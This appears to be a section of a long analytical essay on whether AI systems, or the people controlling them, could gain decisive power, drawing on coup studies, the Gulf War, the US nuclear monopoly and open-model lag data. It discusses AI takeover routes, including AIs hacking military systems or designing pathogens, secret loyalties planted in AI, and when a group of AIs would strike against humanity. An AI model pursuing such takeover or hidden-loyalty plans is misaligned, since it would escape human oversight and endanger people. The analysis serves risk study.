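Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they think people and institutions change slowly, and that this will limit the effects of AI more than its abilities will. They criticize AI executives who assume superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles. They also criticize people who point to an obstacle, such as the years that clinical trials take, and consider the matter closed. They would rather ask how to make the trials faster.

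They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Mathematics is the extreme case of an easily checked task. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the right form, so an AI can find out immediately whether it has succeeded, and it needs no laboratory. Designing a weapon or running a war has neither of these advantages, though simulations can supply some of both.

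In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work. They cited a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine the speed of adoption. Doctors didn't have to wait for a hospital to approve a sepsis tool before they started asking ChatGPT about their patients, and in one study 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

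The AI Futures Project thinks the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models to do research. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. If just one of these organizations built a force, slow adoption by everyone else would not protect anyone from it.

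This argument is convincing about software and decisions, which an organization can change by itself, but less so about factories. Even the most aggressive army has to wait for suppliers, power plants and builders who work at their own pace. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the barriers are higher in industry, though it doesn't think they are insurmountable. Organizational obstacles can also shrink. Kapoor and colleagues want faster drug testing and more adaptable institutions, and the more such reforms succeed, the less anyone can rely on slow institutions to hold back a dangerous system.

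### Weapons that already exist

An AI would not need factories if it could take over existing weapons. Karnofsky suggests that a large population of AIs might break into computer systems worldwide until they could disable or control most military equipment. Armed forces might also already have AIs flying their drones and aircraft. The AIs might instead make a deal with a government or design a pathogen. The pathogen would require a laboratory, but nothing on the scale of Oak Ridge.

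These routes avoid the slowest steps, but not all of them would bring lasting power. Captured drones soon run out of fuel and ammunition unless somebody supplies more. A pathogen can kill people without giving anyone control over the survivors. It would also kill the people who keep the power stations running, so an AI that wanted to survive would have to wait until robots could maintain its computers. Until those robots were built, an AI would depend on people, but it could still do them terrible harm. It also would not need to replace people if enough of them kept working for it, as they do in the first of Davidson and Hadshar's stages.

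## What changes when people control the AI and rivals have AI too

A government or company that commands an AI already employs the people an AI acting alone would depend on. It doesn't have to hide its servers, and it keeps whatever the AI earns. A government also has courts, tax revenue, police and an army. Grace expected most AIs to gain little power because they own nothing, can't vote and inspire little trust, but these limits don't apply to a president who uses an AI.

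Starting closer to the goal makes a large difference when gains build on each other. In the earlier model, each win doubles a contender's strength and any loss ruins it. With a 60 percent chance of winning each round, a contender that starts with a thousandth of the strength it needs must win ten rounds in a row, so its overall chance is less than 1 percent. A state that starts with a quarter of what it needs has to win only twice, so its chance is 36 percent.

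But people who control an AI also face better-equipped opponents, because other governments and companies have AI of their own and know whom to watch. The controllers' advantage then depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, which is much smaller than the gap between the best AI and a person without one.

### Taking over from inside

The people who control an AI may find their own country the easiest to take over. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. But plotters have always needed other people's cooperation. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back from using force, enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it after about six hours.

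Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. A developer might build a secret loyalty into an AI that everyone else believes is serving them, and that AI could pass the loyalty on to any successors it helped design. Or a few people might temporarily have exclusive access to an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or developing weapons.

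Replacing an army with AI takes years and happens in public, so a legislature has time to require that military AI refuse illegal orders. An AI's hidden loyalties are harder to guard against, because an inspector has to find behavior that may appear only in circumstances nobody thought to test. Exclusive access to a superior AI is dangerous only while the lead over rivals lasts, so Davidson and his coauthors want several independent parties to have access to the most capable systems.

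A coup may not take much force. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, concluded in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly try to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting each other. They therefore obey a faction that looks certain to win, and Kokotajlo makes a similar point about conquerors. Machines loyal to the plotters might only have to look unbeatable for a day or two, though officers with their own AI advisers could be harder to bluff.

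### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers how a state might come to dominate without attacking anyone. If two economies both double every thirty years, the ratio between them never changes. But once machines can do all the work, a country could invest its output in more workers, and a larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson represents this with

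*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Under this formula, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and doesn't trade with the rest.

| Growth of the leading bloc | Growth of the rest over the same time | Leading bloc's share |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None yet | 60% |
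| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 67% |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 86% |
| 100-fold | 2.9-fold | 98% |

No real economy could follow the formula for long, since it gives infinite output at a definite date. The leader also needs to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar gain from AI would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

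No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Davidson imagines every country's output falling to a third for a time. He thinks a leader might accept this, since an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon recover. He also considers whether people would refuse to set a precedent for cutting others off. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology might hold the group together, and if the group were a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

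Davidson worries most about the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology, which is easier than inventing it. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would want to sell to foreigners. Their systems might then teach German workers to build robots in German factories. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that would make American companies richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A bloc of allies might make that effort, as might a small group that had already seized control of its government.

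Britain's experience supports his worry. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized the design of a cotton-spinning machine, and helped build a mill in Rhode Island. By the end of the 19th century, American industry had outgrown Britain's. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, but it describes a policy of seeking "global dominance through technology exports". Exports may well bring money and influence, but they also spread the technology that Davidson thinks a country would have to hoard.

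One reader who replied to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on LessWrong expected secrets to become much easier to keep, because no human employee would know anything worth leaking once AIs did the research, and a country with better AI could defend itself better against hackers. The reader thought a head start of years, or perhaps months, could let even a small nation outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The point about spies is good, but keeping research secret does less to protect products, because a foreign buyer can take a robot apart.

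A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so whoever controlled solar power in space would have far more energy than everyone else. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of space.

He thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow the world too, but probably wouldn't. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he expects such capital to take about a year to double when AI first matches people, so the same growth would take nine years. He later wrote that very rapid software progress might make faster doubling more plausible. Even so, the company would have to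 keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout, and its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a military advantage to arrive sooner than an economic one. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference in losses to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and tank sights.

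He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20 to 30 years, which fits his claim that a lead of one to three years could be decisive. But a three-month lead would amount to only about two and a half years of ordinary progress, and armies whose equipment is further apart than that still fight on roughly equal terms. He suggests that a few months might be enough during an "intelligence explosion", but that would require progress far faster than a century's worth in a decade.

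Technology probably doesn't fully explain the coalition's victory over Iraq in 1991. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before its ground attack. In a 1996 article on the war, Biddle pointed out that American marines with older tanks also lost very few men. He argued that the new weapons were so deadly because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as digging in badly and failing to post proper lookouts. A more skillful army might have suffered much less from the same technology.

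The victory also left Saddam Hussein's government in place for twelve more years. According to a U.S. Air Force history of the ceasefire talks, the coalition occupied nearly a fifth of Iraq, but Iraq's general agreed to a ceasefire line once he understood that nobody would demand a new border. When the United States returned in 2003, it took Baghdad in about three weeks, but most of its roughly 4,500 deaths came in the guerrilla war that followed.

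So the Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win a battle with few losses, but not that it brings "complete world domination", Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that people who favor racing seldom use that term. Amodei, for example, writes of "robust military superiority", which is a much lower standard.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent by finding hidden submarines, disabling launchers and improving missile defense. He mentions Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones. If the same defense faced 300 nuclear missiles, three would get through and could destroy three cities. A leader who wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would need a higher success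 rate than that, and could never rehearse the whole operation.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever made. The Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

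For much of that time the United States had very few bombs, about nine in the middle of 1946 and thirteen a year later. In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that none of them was assembled and ready to use. By 1949 the country had well over a hundred, but military planners still doubted that they would be enough. That year a committee of officers studied a plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. They expected about 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost some 27 million people, and the committee did not expect it to surrender. They thought the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe.

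Restraint also played a part. Most Americans wanted their soldiers home, and in 1946 the government proposed placing atomic energy under international control, which the Soviets rejected. Von Neumann, whose brilliance had helped make the bomb work, was among those who favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up an arsenal, but he didn't persuade the government to do so.

The monopoly then ended sooner than American intelligence analysts expected, since they had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and everyone had known since Hiroshima that such a weapon could work. According to Davidson, something similar happened in AI when OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024 and published a graph that made the method much easier for others to reproduce.

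A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites America's loss of its nuclear monopoly as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring decisive power. The comparison is partly right. Rivals would probably catch up in AI too, and attacking them would be more dangerous now that several have nuclear weapons. But America's early shortage of bombs is a weaker guide to AI, since a developer can run many copies of a finished model at once on computers it already has. Restraint also depends on who is in charge. Truman had to think about voters and allies, while a small group that had just staged a coup might not.

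The American nuclear arsenal became large only around the time the Soviets tested their own bomb. If the leader in AI took as long to build new weapons as its rivals took to catch up, its monopoly would also end about when the weapons were ready. But unlike a bomb, an AI might improve its own successors and its owner's weapons while the monopoly lasted.

### How long a lead lasts

Researchers can estimate how quickly AI spreads by comparing closed models, available only through their developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first reached each leading open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days at its release a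 month earlier, because the lag increases by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that the lag was longer for hacking and that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was the best open one. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found very different lags depending on whether the test questions were public.

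| Comparison | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. People inside such a company would be best placed to misuse an AI, so the lead relevant to a coup could be longer than any in the table.

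Leads between the top companies are shorter still. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In November, it reported a new record by Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The leading company has close competitors in its own country, which makes Davidson's scenario of a lasting monopoly seem difficult to achieve.

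Computing power is less evenly spread than models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. New capacity is doubling every nine months. If total capacity in both countries grew at that pace, China would need a little over two years to reach the current American level. A country could therefore be three months behind in AI quality but much further behind in how many copies it could run.

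People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Davidson notes that any company selling access to its AI gives foreign developers a chance to do this. But he says DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, which can be done without using a rival's outputs.

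The difference matters because a leader could stop most distillation by keeping its best models to itself, though it would lose many sales. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, withholding models would increase the lead. If Chinese developers can do nearly as well without distillation, it would help the leader little.

### Whether months could be enough

A lead of a few months gives a larger advantage when AI improves faster. If ability doubles in a fixed time, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lead time / doubling time).

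| Length of the lead | Ability doubles every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

If AI research speeds itself up, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and a steady lead of three months turns into a growing lead in ability. This is the most convincing reason to think a few months could decide a contest. But a system 64 times better at research doesn't make its owner 64 times more powerful, and the table can't show how much power the owner would gain.

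A lead also has to last long enough to be used. In three months, a state might find flaws in its rival's computer networks or plan a campaign with the forces it already has. It could hardly build a new generation of drones in that time, because Davidson and Hadshar expect even robot factories to take about a year to copy themselves. A rival three months behind would have its own version of the better AI before the leader's new weapons came off the production line. A lead of a few months is therefore most likely to be enough if the leader can use software to disable its rival's existing forces or AI projects. Aschenbrenner gives hacking that could shut down an older military as an example of an advantage that might not require wide deployment.

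A short lead gives the leader a reason to attack before it disappears. Rivals can work this out too, so they may act first.

### Sabotage and defense

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which saw a rival approaching AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project, because its own survival might be at stake. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would try for dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

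Large data centers are good targets for sabotage because they are hard to hide or move, and some use as much electricity as a city. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, while sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, when the saboteur can only guess how close it is. A breakthrough in software might not change anything that satellites can see. A state could wait too long for proof, or start a war over a false alarm. The threat of sabotage is therefore more credible if progress depends on enormous new machines than if it depends on new software that runs on old ones.

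Rivals can also use AI to protect themselves, and software security gives an early indication of how that might go. Serious flaws were found so fast in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees signs that defenders are adding people and money to repair the damage, although emergency responders are under strain. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a model months behind the best closed ones, worked out flaws in the Firefox browser from repairs that had not yet reached users. It then built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

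That test is bad news for ordinary defenders, because a fix does nothing until people install it. It also weakens the case that the leader would dominate, because a rival with an older AI could still do the leader a lot of harm. Defenders do best when their AI can examine the code before attackers see it and somebody acts quickly on what it finds.

People defending themselves against a hostile AI would also need help from AI systems they could trust. Copies of the same model might share whatever flaw made the first one hostile. Systems from different companies would be less likely to share it, though similar training data and methods may produce similar flaws.

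### Several would-be conquerors

The LessWrong post *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* (2024) considers what would happen if several groups of AIs each hoped to take over. Cortés attacked when he did partly because he wanted to conquer Mexico before another Spaniard could. A group of AIs might likewise strike before it was strong enough to be sure of winning, because it feared a competitor would seize the data centers first. People might then defeat the first attempt.

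Suppose a group would have a 40 percent chance of beating humanity today and an 80 percent chance in a year, but would lose everything if another group moved first. It should wait only if the chance of a rival moving first is below 50 percent. If each rival has a 20 percent chance of moving within the year, then with three rivals the chance that at least one moves is 49 percent, and the group should wait. With four rivals the chance rises to 59 percent, so the group should strike immediately, even though its chance of winning would double if it could safely wait.

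More competitors would thus make each attempt weaker, but there might also be more attempts. If people faced four separate attempts, each with a 40 percent chance of success, and learned nothing from surviving the early ones, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87 percent. The benefit of having more competitors depends on people learning enough from a first failed attempt to prevent a second.

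A group that attacked early would also want human allies, as Cortés did. The post suggests that AIs might keep their promises to such allies to earn a reputation for honesty, and terrorize everyone else for much the same reason. People could also exploit quarrels among the AIs. But each human faction would be tempted to side with an AI before its enemies did, so competition among AIs could divide people as easily as protect them.

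Rivalry among stronger powers has protected some weaker countries but not others. Siam, now Thailand, gave up territory to Britain and France but stayed independent, partly because neither empire wanted the other to have it and both found it useful to have a country between them. Poland's three strong neighbors in the eighteenth century were able to agree on shares, and they divided it until nothing was left. AIs that could make and enforce agreements better than human governments might find such a division easier.

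*The Polarity Problem* compares one dominant AI with many by supposing that each AI has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, meaning that it shares humanity's values. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one is friendly rises to 65 percent, but on average only one of the ten would be. A lone friendly AI might protect people if the others needed its cooperation, but might achieve very little if they could outvote or overpower it. The 65 percent figure also assumes that the AIs' values are independent, which may not be true because developers learn from each other.

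### Relying on a more capable servant

Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator could have a robotic army and police "programmed to be perfectly obedient", which would end the risk of coups and popular rebellions. This assumes the dictator knows how to make an AI obey and can tell whether it does. He could be wrong, for example, if the army has what Davidson and his coauthors call hidden loyalties and answers to whoever trained it.

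Rulers have misjudged the loyalty of human soldiers before. The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought slave soldiers, the Mamluks, because he expected them to be more loyal than free men with families and tribes. In 1250, months after his death, they killed his son, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. Cortés also followed his own plans when he marched on Mexico in defiance of the governor who had sent him.

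People can rely safely on surgeons and lawyers who know more than they do, partly because a patient can get a second opinion and a surgeon who harms people can lose his license or go to prison. Controllers who obey the law could use similar protections, by having rival companies' systems and outside experts check an AI's work. People seizing power illegally would lack most of these protections. They couldn't show their plans to outside inspectors, and the officials and soldiers they replaced would no longer be there to stop the AI.

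A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that if AIs carried out a coup and then handed power to the person who had ordered it, that would be some evidence that they obeyed people. But the commenter thinks that attempting such a coup would probably also make it very easy for a disloyal AI to take over, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with power and couldn't easily use other people to control it. The plotters would already have put the AI in charge of an army, so a disloyal AI could take power without having to defeat the army first.
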